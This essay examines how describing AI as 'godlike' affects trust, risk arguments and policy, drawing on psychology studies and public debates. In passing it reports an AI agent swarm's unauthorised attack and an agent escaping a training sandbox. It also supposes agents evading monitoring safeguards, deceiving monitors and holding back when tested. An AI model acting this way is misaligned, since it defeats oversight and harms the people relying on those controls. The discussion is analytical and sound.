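In a second experiment, participants had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. Just before each string, the researchers briefly showed a hidden cue referring to a god, a machine or a natural creature. After cues about gods or machines, participants recognised religious words faster than neutral ones. This suggests that people associate AI with religion, but it doesn't show that they hold religious beliefs about AI. Similarly, people recognise "nurse" faster after seeing "doctor" because they associate the two words, not because they believe doctors are nurses.

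Few people compare AI to a god without prompting. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 for the best metaphor for how AI works. The most common answers were a tool and a brain, at about 10% each. About 1% (141 people) described something like a god, although such answers became more common over the period. Another 4% chose a genie, a wizard or a similar being.

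People who compared AI to a god trusted it more and were more willing to use it. This held after Cheng and colleagues controlled for age, gender, ethnicity, how often people used AI, and how warm and competent their metaphors made it sound. But each person answered only once, so trust may have led people to see AI as godlike rather than the reverse, and the researchers rule out causal conclusions for this reason. The metaphor question also came first, so thinking of a god may have influenced people's answers about trust. The link is also modest. Demographics and AI use explained 12% of the variation in trust, and all 20 types of metaphor together explained only another 3%.

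The answers also show that people associate different attributes with a godlike AI. One person wrote that AI is like a god because it knows everything. Another imagined a deity that has more data than people do but lacks empathy and morality. Someone who calls AI "godlike" therefore cannot know which attributes a listener will assume.

The "blessed by the algorithm" posts that Beth Singler collected in a 2020 article are good evidence of how people talk, but weak evidence of what they expect. Someone who thanks the algorithm for an empty row on a plane may be joking, and doesn't necessarily think the airline's software is all-knowing.

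### Religious thoughts and advice from machines

If people connect AI with God, thinking about God might make them more willing to take an AI's advice. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported this effect across eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants. Participants with God in mind were more willing to consider AI recommendations about entertainment, food, investment funds and dental procedures.

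Even if the effect is real, it does not support the suspected mechanism. Karataş and Cutright concluded that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, which makes human advisers less attractive. They also tested whether people accept AI because it seems mysterious in the same way God does, and found no support for that explanation.

The effect may not be real. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) closely repeated the five online experiments in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* and did not find it. FORRT's replication database lists their results under the original paper's title, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. Four of the correlations are between 0.00 and 0.03, and a correlation of 0.03 accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation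 between people.

Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not explain why their results differed. In *Reply to Moore et al* (Karataş and Cutright, 2024), the original researchers proposed that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instructions and on what they already think of AI. They may be right, but an effect that disappears in careful repetitions is a weak basis for claims about the public. A similar finding from 2015, that thinking of God makes people take more risks, also failed its first preregistered replication (British Psychological Society, 2020).

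Surveys of religious people have given more consistent results. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two rounds for *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*. Those who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33.

The main reason seems to be that religious people ask for more moral advice in general. The researchers' list included 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI, and religious people consulted those more often too. Seeing AI as a moral authority played a smaller role, accounting for about 23% of the link that the measured factors could explain in the first survey and 32% in the second. People may also come to see chatbots as authorities because they already use them. Zheng and colleagues note that chatbots resemble gods in some ways, such as being always available and seeming to know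 almost everything, but their surveys did not measure whether participants saw the resemblance.

*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* reports an experiment on the opposite question, whether AI affects religion. The researchers randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about three advances either in AI or in other sciences, and found that learning about AI reduced religious conviction. They also wanted to know whether people see AI, like God, as operating outside the laws of nature, but they avoided prompting participants to think of automation as "God-like" because this could have affected the answers about religion. Instead, they asked whether people associated each field with discovering and applying laws of nature. That was sensible for their purpose, but even this experiment did not test how calling AI "God-like" affects people.

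Another possibility is that trust in AI resembles superstition. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, had 238 people fill in fake astrology and personality assessments and play an investment game. The participants then received invented predictions about their future investing, supposedly from AI, astrology and personality psychology. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the ones from AI. People who scored 20 points higher on a scale of paranormal belief, which ran from 15 to 95, rated the AI predictions on average about 0.4 points more valid on a seven-point scale.

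Lee and colleagues call this "rational superstition", but a simpler explanation may be that some people accept personal predictions more readily than others do, whatever the source, especially if the predictions are flattering. Belief in the AI predictions was even more closely related to belief in the personality predictions, which involve nothing supernatural. Participants who received favourable predictions also rated them 1.19 points more valid than other participants rated unfavourable ones. No participant read a description of AI as godlike, so the experiment cannot show what effect such a description would have had.

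### Inferring goodness from intelligence

There is better evidence that people infer qualities nobody has mentioned. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 people to test whether readers expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral.

In one study, 331 people in Britain read either that experts predict AI will become far more intelligent than the most intelligent human, or that experts predict it can never become smart in the way people are. In another study, 374 people read about an invented system called OmegaAI, which either identified a promising vaccine or failed to. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

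| Rating | AI will never match people | AI will far surpass people | OmegaAI fails | OmegaAI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 4.21 | 6.13 | 3.60 | 5.42 |
| Morality | 2.57 | 3.20 | 2.72 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.26 | 3.80 | 3.10 | 4.63 |
| Danger | 4.05 | 5.08 | 4.39 | 4.07 |

Readers of the text about superhuman AI expected it to be more moral, more trustworthy and more dangerous, although the text described only its intelligence. Perceived danger rose about twice as much as trust. When OmegaAI used its intelligence to find a vaccine, trust rose much more and perceived danger did not rise. OmegaAI may have seemed moral because the vaccine was useful, so Myers and Everett used more general descriptions in their later studies.

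In some of these studies, Myers and Everett told readers to take "intelligence" to mean only the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals were. Readers still expected a more intelligent AI to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. They expected this more strongly of an AI that suddenly became more intelligent than of a man called Tom who did. This is a mistake if a system can be very good at achieving goals and still have bad ones. Myers and Everett accept that more capable models tend to agree better with human moral judgements at present, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. A reader who judged a model's morals by its intelligence alone would be wrong about a capable model without that training.

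These results support the second step of the mechanism, with some limits. The study had no neutral text about AI's future, so the pessimistic text may have caused part of the difference by lowering people's ratings. The researchers did not ask whether AI would be infallible, all-seeing or impossible to resist. Even people who read about superhuman AI rated its morality at 3.20, below the middle of the scale, and expected it to be less moral than a person, so they were far from treating it as perfectly good.

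People also made this inference when the description had no religious language. If "far more intelligent than any human" is enough to make people expect other qualities, avoiding the word "godlike" would not solve the problem. The word might strengthen the inference, but these studies cannot show whether it does.

Descriptions of a chatbot's role can have a similar effect. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment with 470 people, some of whom watched one of three short videos about language models. The researchers asked about mental abilities such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Presenting the models as companions changed which abilities people thought the models had.

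### Changing the words but not the facts

The closest test of wording so far is of humanlike language, not godlike language. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) prepared two versions of each of several published articles about language models and recommendation systems, which suggest videos or products. One version says nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other has "the mechanisms behind them".

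Each of 718 Americans read one version and answered questions before and afterwards about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

A small effect could still exist. For a standard comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each group is about

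$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. With about 360 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.21. In the British study of texts about AI's future, the difference in expected morality was 0.48.

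Effects also shrink when they depend on several steps. If the word "godlike" raised belief in an AI's infallibility by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of that belief raised trust by 0.3 standard deviations, trust would rise by only 0.09 standard deviations. Researchers would need more than 1,900 people in each group to detect that. Hou and colleagues point out that even small effects could matter if many people encounter the same language repeatedly.

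It is also unclear how far their result applies to religious words. People constantly say that computers "think," often without meaning anything by it. "Godlike" is rarer and more extreme, so readers may pay more attention to it, or they may dismiss it as advertising.

A label can affect how people judge a chatbot when it directly describes what to expect. In a 2023 experiment, researchers told some participants that a chatbot was benevolent and others that it was neutral or manipulative. Those who expected benevolence found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective, according to Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023). Their expectations also affected what they wrote to it. But "benevolent" already implies that the chatbot means well. The experiment did not test the worry about "godlike", which is that people will infer claims nobody has made.

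### Whether vivid language can help

Vivid language might also draw attention to a real problem, which is why Ian Hogarth wrote of "God-like AI". If AI really is dangerous, readers who become more worried may be judging the risk more accurately.

Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people extracts from articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Within an hour, these readers viewed AI's effect on society less positively and were less confident that testing could make it safe.

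The experiment only compared answers before and after reading. The questions about safety testing were also different the second time, which may explain part of the change in those answers. The extracts contained arguments and facts as well as dramatic language, and the experiment could not separate their effects. Hou and colleagues suspect that a text's content matters more than its style.

There was no clear sign that readers became resigned. The evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive, and their views on whether AI would replace human workers changed little or not at all. Having less confidence in safety tests could lead someone to give up or to demand better tests, and nobody asked the readers which they would do.

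The main argument for vivid language is that it gets people to read, which these experiments could not test. Hou and colleagues paid their participants $16.50 each and excluded those who did badly on a reading test. Outside an experiment, a headline about "godlike AI" may attract people who would have ignored one about "advanced AI". A newspaper could test this by showing each reader one of the two headlines at random, counting how many opened the article, and asking them a week later what they remembered.

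Researchers would also need to check whether the language makes people's beliefs more accurate. They could give three groups the same description of an AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. The first group would read only the description, the second would also read that the AI is "godlike", and the third would read all of that plus a sentence about the AI's limits. Everyone would judge whether such an AI could find serious flaws in widely used software, which today's systems already do, and whether it could predict the weather on a particular day ten years ahead, which is almost certainly impossible.

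The word "godlike" would be a useful warning if it made people more likely to give the right answer about software and didn't change their answers about the weather. If it also made them believe the impossible forecast, the critics would be right about the inference. The last group's answers would then show whether one sentence is enough to prevent that inference. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment could detect differences of a fifth of a standard deviation.

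## How godlike descriptions affect arguments over risk and policy

Godlike descriptions of AI can distort an argument in opposite directions. People may take them at face value and reason as if AI will be able to do anything, or they may dismiss the risks because the descriptions sound like religion. Either way, they stop asking what a particular system could do.

### Inflation

Describing AI as godlike makes safeguards look useless. Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which stops half of an AI agent's attempts to escape monitoring. If they work independently, one attempt in eight gets past all three, and a fourth like them would cut that to one in sixteen. An AI that could do anything would get past all four every time. A capable agent might get past several safeguards with the same trick, in which case they would give much less protection than this calculation suggests. Engineers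 can test for that, but they have no reason to if they assume the agent always succeeds.

Inflated descriptions of AI also make its benefits look certain. O'Sullivan complains that AI companies answer criticism of their energy use by citing the hope that AGI will solve climate change. If success has value $V$ and probability $p$, its expected benefit is $pV$. When $V$ is infinite, a 1% chance of success has the same expected benefit as a 99% chance, and either outweighs any finite loss. If failure would be infinitely bad as well, the overall expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

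Very large finite numbers can have a similar effect. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski objected to them in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on his website, Idle Words. He quoted a passage from Bostrom's book in which the happiness of each possible future life is one teardrop of joy, and together the teardrops could refill the oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. That number depends on how many people might live in the future, so giving up the idea of an unlimited machine would not make it much smaller.

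People tend to overlook AI systems that fall between today's chatbots and a machine god. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents launched an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* reports that Amodei cited the attack in September when he warned that within a year a more capable swarm, about as badly misaligned, could hypothetically take over the entire internet and cause a financial catastrophe. Such a swarm would not have to know everything. Banks could prepare for it by keeping offline backups and giving their own agents fewer passwords, but someone who expects either a harmless chatbot or an unstoppable god may see no point in doing so.

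The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research has suggested another alternative to seeing superintelligence as either salvation or destruction. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he thinks it has existed for thousands of years as a collective system. The comparison is useful because states and large companies can do things that no individual could, and people have still found ways to restrain them. But those restraints developed for organisations made of people and may not work on a much faster one made of software.

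### The exchange between Pinker and Aaronson

In June 2022 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson argued about whether superintelligence makes sense. Aaronson published the exchange on his blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* It began with the question of whether bigger versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, would lead to general intelligence.

Pinker found most descriptions of general AI either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it doesn't explain what "smarter" means. The mystical descriptions credit AI with an "omniscient, omnipotent, and clairvoyant power to solve any problem". He preferred to define intelligence as the ability to use information to reach a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, so he concluded that there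 are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected "just better and better gadgets", with no "omnipotent superintelligence" and no existential threat.

Pinker is right that no physical system can foresee everything, and this rules out omnipotence. But a gadget can be dangerous without being omnipotent, as a nuclear missile is, so his argument doesn't rule out the existential threat he dismisses in the same sentence.

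Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, so he gave an example: an AI that responds to everything as Albert Einstein would have, but thinks a thousand times faster. It would do a year of thinking in less than nine hours and ten years of thinking in less than four days. Given what Einstein knew about physics in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson added sped-up versions of the mathematician John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, each able to work with thousands of copies of itself. These AIs would have limited ability to manipulate the physical world, but he thought people would soon have little intellectual work left except to understand and carry out the AIs' ideas.

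Pinker replied that Einstein was brilliant at only some things. In the early 1950s Einstein advised creating a world government, and this advice would have been no more practical if he had given it in seconds. Pinker also argued that speed hardly helps in a search for theories, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories, a search that runs a thousand times faster can only reach theories about ten bits longer, since $2^{10} \approx 1000$. He added that experiments would still take just as long.

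In the comments, Aaronson pointed out that the simulated Einstein would have Einstein's talent for finding good theories without trying them all, as well as the extra speed. This is a good answer about search. Pinker was right about experiments, but Aaronson had allowed for them, since his Einstein would have to wait what felt like an extremely long time for human physicists to do them. Relativity also suits Aaronson's example unusually well, because Einstein worked mostly from results other people had already published, whereas a simulated cancer researcher would spend far more time waiting for experiments.

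A second exchange followed in July, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022). A friend of Aaronson's had asked whether general intelligence could extend well beyond the highest level seen in humans, though "not to godlike infinity". Pinker answered by comparing superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone could list those powers and recognise someone who had them, he argued, but that doesn't mean a single advanced physiology could produce them all. Steroids make people stronger and faster, but nobody expects larger doses to produce Superman. Engineers have used separate technologies to build machines that fly and machines that detect X-rays.

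Aaronson thought Pinker had moved from treating superintelligence as incoherent, like a square circle, to treating it as coherent but physically impossible, like a perpetual motion machine. If that was Pinker's new position, as it seemed to be, he needed a reason to think that physics forbids superintelligence. The limits of human brains aren't such a reason, because the width of the birth canal and the body's limited energy kept brains small, and they did not evolve to do algebraic number theory. Aaronson also asked what would happen when machines could do everything important much better than people. He wrote that we can call aeroplanes and smartphones "mere tools" only because we can still do many things that they can't.

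Pinker's Superman comparison is a good warning against exaggerating what AI could do, but it is a much weaker objection to the more modest claim that Aaronson was defending. The evidence has also changed since 2022. Pinker wrote then that nobody used GPT-3 for email or legal briefs except to show how well it could imitate them. Aaronson expected to learn by the end of the decade whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs, and by the autumn of 2026 AI systems had proved several famous conjectures. A system that proves theorems, writes software and drafts legal briefs is hard to describe as a gadget for one job, though this doesn't mean that one system will necessarily do everything important better than people.

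Pinker thought each of AI's dangers would need its own mixture of "policies and patches", as falls, fires and drownings do. This is sensible advice for a program that unfairly rejects job applicants, but it is less convincing for an agent that can both break into computers and deceive the people monitoring it, because the agent could use one ability to defeat a patch meant to limit the other.

### Whether resemblance to religion counts against a claim

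Cegłowski's talk explains why someone might dismiss superintelligence without refuting the arguments for it. He asks his audience to imagine visitors in strange robes who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. A listener could examine their arguments, which he calls the inside view, and may find them irrefutable. On the outside view, the listener notices that the visitors wear robes, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concludes that they are a cult. Cegłowski thinks belief in superintelligence fails on both views. He calls it a form of religion, whose followers feel great urgency, ask for money and expect a machine with "all the attributes of God".

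Maciej Cegłowski's talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People" gives fair examples of intelligence failing to bring power. Stephen Hawking, he says, could not have talked his cat into a carrier, and Australian soldiers with machine guns lost a campaign against emus in the 1930s. But the premises he attributes to Nick Bostrom don't include an all-powerful machine. In Cegłowski's summary, self-improvement stops at a natural limit, and the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart. He introduces the all-powerful machine himself when he compares AI with a genie and with God.

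Bayes' rule shows how much the outside view should count:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{signs})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{signs})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{signs} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{signs} \mid \text{false})}.$$

The "signs" are features such as urgency and appeals for money. If they accompany every false warning and one true warning in ten, seeing them should lower a listener's odds that the warning is true by a factor of ten. But people who had found a real danger to humanity would also sound urgent and ask for money. If the signs accompany nine true warnings in ten, the odds fall by only 10%.

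Two examples in Cegłowski's talk support checking a strange claim before rejecting it. The talk opens with an apocalyptic-sounding concern, raised before the first atomic bomb test, that the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists at Los Alamos worked out the answer and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Near the end, Cegłowski adds that modern physics would have sounded like "pure mysticism" to an alchemist.

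Ruby Thelot draws the opposite conclusion in *The AI Apocalypse* (2026). The essay matches warnings about AI to a six-stage religious pattern that begins in a corrupt world, passes through disaster and ends in utopia. Thelot therefore considers the warnings "of less concern in the making of policy" and more interesting as a sign of ancient anxieties. But Thelot also illustrates the pattern with scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids do hit the Earth, so a government that received such a warning ought to check the orbit even though the warning fits the pattern.

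Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses. The list is a good reason to distrust people who predict the end of the world, but a weaker one than it seems, because if a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to add it.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known accusation of this kind in June 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he wrote that concern about AI risk had "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult", meaning a group that expects a catastrophe to transform the world. To show this, he quoted Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism with AI inserted in brackets. Yet the same essay describes AI's benefits in godlike terms. It promises every child a tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable, infinitely helpful", and imagines AI helping people to cure all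 diseases and travel between the stars.

The writer Alan Jacobs pointed out this inconsistency in notes on a copy of the essay, which describes AI as infinitely compassionate on one page and as only code that wants nothing on another. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he objects that calling people a cult does not answer whether AI could.

Andreessen argues that AI cannot want to kill anyone, because it is not alive and did not evolve to fight for survival. But a system doesn't have to be alive to pursue a goal; a chess program, for example, plays to win. He also asks what would prove the warnings wrong. It is reasonable to ask this of anyone who predicts a catastrophe, and equally of anyone who promises a cure for all diseases.

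The philosopher Émile Torres also applies the comparison to the promises. Torres calls the faith in a coming age of intelligence a "secular religion", invented by atheists whose lives lacked the meaning that traditional religion provides. Torres grew up among evangelical Christians who expected the end of the world, then joined the New Atheists, then the movement around AI, which Torres later left. Writing in The Immanent Frame, Suzanne van Geuns, who studies religion at the University of Wisconsin, calls the term "not a gotcha but a guidepost" that shows scholars where to look when people expect miracles. She thinks trying to rescue the believers usually obscures more than it reveals.

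Torres may be right about why the idea attracts people, but a comforting belief can still be true. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe if it had a sufficient advantage over people does not depend on AI having any divine attribute, so showing that no machine could be a god does not refute it. Motives matter more when outsiders cannot check a claim themselves. Gavin Merrifield, the general secretary of Christians in Science, told Evangelicals Now that he was "a little cynical" about AI companies calling for caution just as their share prices looked shaky. This possible financial motive is a good reason to ask for evidence from outside the companies.

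The other Christians interviewed for the same article considered what AI could do, even though two of them compared it with the Tower of Babel. John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought talk of human extinction seemed overblown but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. He rejected the extreme claim but accepted the smaller one, which critics leave unexamined when they only deflate godlike descriptions of AI.

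### Resilience, restriction and inevitability

Some people want governments to restrict the development of dangerous AI, while others, including Narayanan and Kapoor, put more weight on resilience, which means making society better able to withstand whatever AI does. In a simple model, the expected harm from AI is

$$pH,$$

where $p$ is the probability that someone builds a dangerous system and $H$ is the harm it would do. Restriction mainly reduces $p$, and resilience mainly reduces $H$. If $p$ is 20% and $H$ is 100, the expected harm is 20. Halving either one brings it down to 10, and halving both brings it down to 5.

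Godlike language makes one or both of these policies seem pointless. If nothing could stop the AI, nobody can reduce $H$, and prohibition is the only policy left. If the AI is certain to arrive, nobody can reduce $p$. People who believe both have no policy left, except perhaps to try to ensure that the right company builds it first. Those who think the whole subject is theology see no reason to fund either policy.

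In a December 2025 essay, O'Sullivan argues that technology leaders make superintelligence seem inevitable by repeating that it is coming, and that this story benefits them. In his account, investors provide more money because AGI seems near, governments delay regulation for fear of holding back their own companies, and the executives who warn of disaster come to seem necessary to prevent it. O'Sullivan wants citizens to decide instead. His suggestions include giving workers a say over the software that manages them, requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they release it, and setting international limits on the most dangerous research.

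Some of these proposals would suit people who take superintelligence very seriously. By September 2026, 70 British MPs and peers from several parties were calling for an international agreement to ban its development. A ban makes sense only if superintelligence is avoidable, so people can fear it without believing it is inevitable.

OpenAI's leaders have also avoided calling it inevitable. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" and wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company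 would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

This proposal treats superintelligence as a matter of degree. Nobody could ask how far an unlimited AI exceeded people, or allow it to go a little further next year. Evidence can also help settle where to put a threshold, although the companies disagree about perplexity, the measure that OpenAI suggested. But Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They argue that shared rules are necessary so that cautious companies don't fall behind. O'Sullivan would probably point out that a company racing to build superintelligence is again offering to help guard against it.

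### Evidence that language has changed policy

Critics often claim that talk of superintelligence has already shaped the law. O'Sullivan cites an American executive order that put its toughest demands on developers of the largest models, a British taskforce that focused on extreme risks, and a section on future dangers in the European Union's AI Act. He argues that this attention crowds out harms such as the algorithmic management of warehouse workers. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho likewise writes in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that fears of "malicious superintelligence and killer robots" have overshadowed political and economic risks.

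They may be right, but O'Sullivan's examples don't show that language was the cause. The American order also dealt with civil rights, labour and discrimination, and the European law also regulates present harms, as he acknowledges. President Trump had revoked the American order in January 2025, almost a year before O'Sullivan's essay appeared. O'Sullivan says the idea spread because a well-resourced movement gave it money and access to power. If so, the movement might have had much the same influence with plainer words. In Britain, Ian Hogarth became head of the taskforce two months after his essay on "God-like AI", but the timing alone doesn't show that the phrase helped him get the job.

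In the better-documented cases, events influenced language or policy. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reports that Andreessen said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington". By his own account, then, alarm among policymakers led to his accusation of a cult. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

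Documenting the link that critics allege would take different evidence. Historians could compare drafts of a law with the briefings its drafters received, and look for provisions added because of a claim about godlike AI. To test whether talk of superintelligence crowds out attention to present harms, researchers could count the hours a parliament spent on workplace surveillance before and after a surge in such talk. If the hours rose too, the alarm may have drawn attention to present harms as well.

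### Restating five common sentences

One remedy for both inflation and deflation is to restate a sweeping sentence as a bounded claim, with a task, a comparison and a time. The table restates five sentences this way. The third repeats one of Andreessen's hopes. Van Geuns quotes the fourth from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and O'Sullivan attributes the fifth to technology executives.

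| Common sentence | Bounded claim | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| "It will know everything" | By the end of 2028, an AI will answer more new questions from 50 academic fields correctly than a team of leading specialists who have a week to look things up | A blind test with answers that the examiners keep secret |
| "Nothing could stop it" | By the end of 2027, an AI agent with an ordinary employee's access will evade a good security team for 24 hours more often than the best human hackers do | Repeated trials on an isolated copy of a company's network |
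| "It will cure all disease" | Because of treatments designed by AI, patients diagnosed with pancreatic cancer in 2035 will be twice as likely to survive for five years as those diagnosed in 2025 | Randomised trials and cancer records, with final figures after 2040 |
| "It will soon be smarter than the sum of humans" | By 2030, an AI will solve more problems in a month from a fixed list of 100 open research problems than 1,000 experts working together can solve in a year | Results on a list published in advance |
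| "AGI is coming whether we like it or not" | Even if the United States and China ban the largest training runs in 2027, by 2035 someone will build an AI that does 90% of office jobs as well as a typical worker | How well inspectors can detect secret training, and how quickly the computing power needed falls |

The numbers are only examples, and someone who believes one of the original sentences can choose different ones. A person who won't accept any numbers may not have a definite belief about what will happen.

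The restated claims can also turn out partly right. One working safeguard would refute "nothing could stop it", taken literally, but would be little evidence about the danger. Suppose the security team stops the agent in all 300 trials. An agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail every trial only about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$, so the tested agent's chance is probably below 1%. Even a chance just under 1% may be too high, because an agent that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 independent attempts. The trials would also be misleading if the agent recognised the test and held back.

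Testing the claim about cancer requires randomised trials because survival figures can improve without anyone living longer. If a new scan finds a tumour a year earlier, the patient survives a year longer after diagnosis even if they die on the same date. The claim about AGI is harder to test because nobody can observe the effect of a ban that governments never adopt. But governments can at least investigate the restated claim, whereas "whether we like it or not" implies that their decisions make no difference.

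Bounded claims have important drawbacks. The pancreatic cancer sentence would make a poor slogan, and doubling survival for one disease is far less than many people reasonably hope for. Deadlines can also mislead, since a prediction that fails in 2028 may come true in 2029. The 1,000 experts in the fourth sentence are a poor substitute for eight billion people, but nobody knows how to organise all of humanity to work on one list of problems.

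The most serious loss in replacing godlike descriptions with a list of bounded claims is that the list omits abilities nobody has thought of. An AI could pass every safety test and then cause harm in some other way. "It could do anything" conveys that danger but not its size. Safety researchers could estimate the size by asking a panel to list every serious kind of AI incident they can imagine for the next two years, sealing the list, and later counting how many of the incidents that happened were missing from it. If half were missing, companies would have good reason to leave much wider safety margins than their tests suggest.
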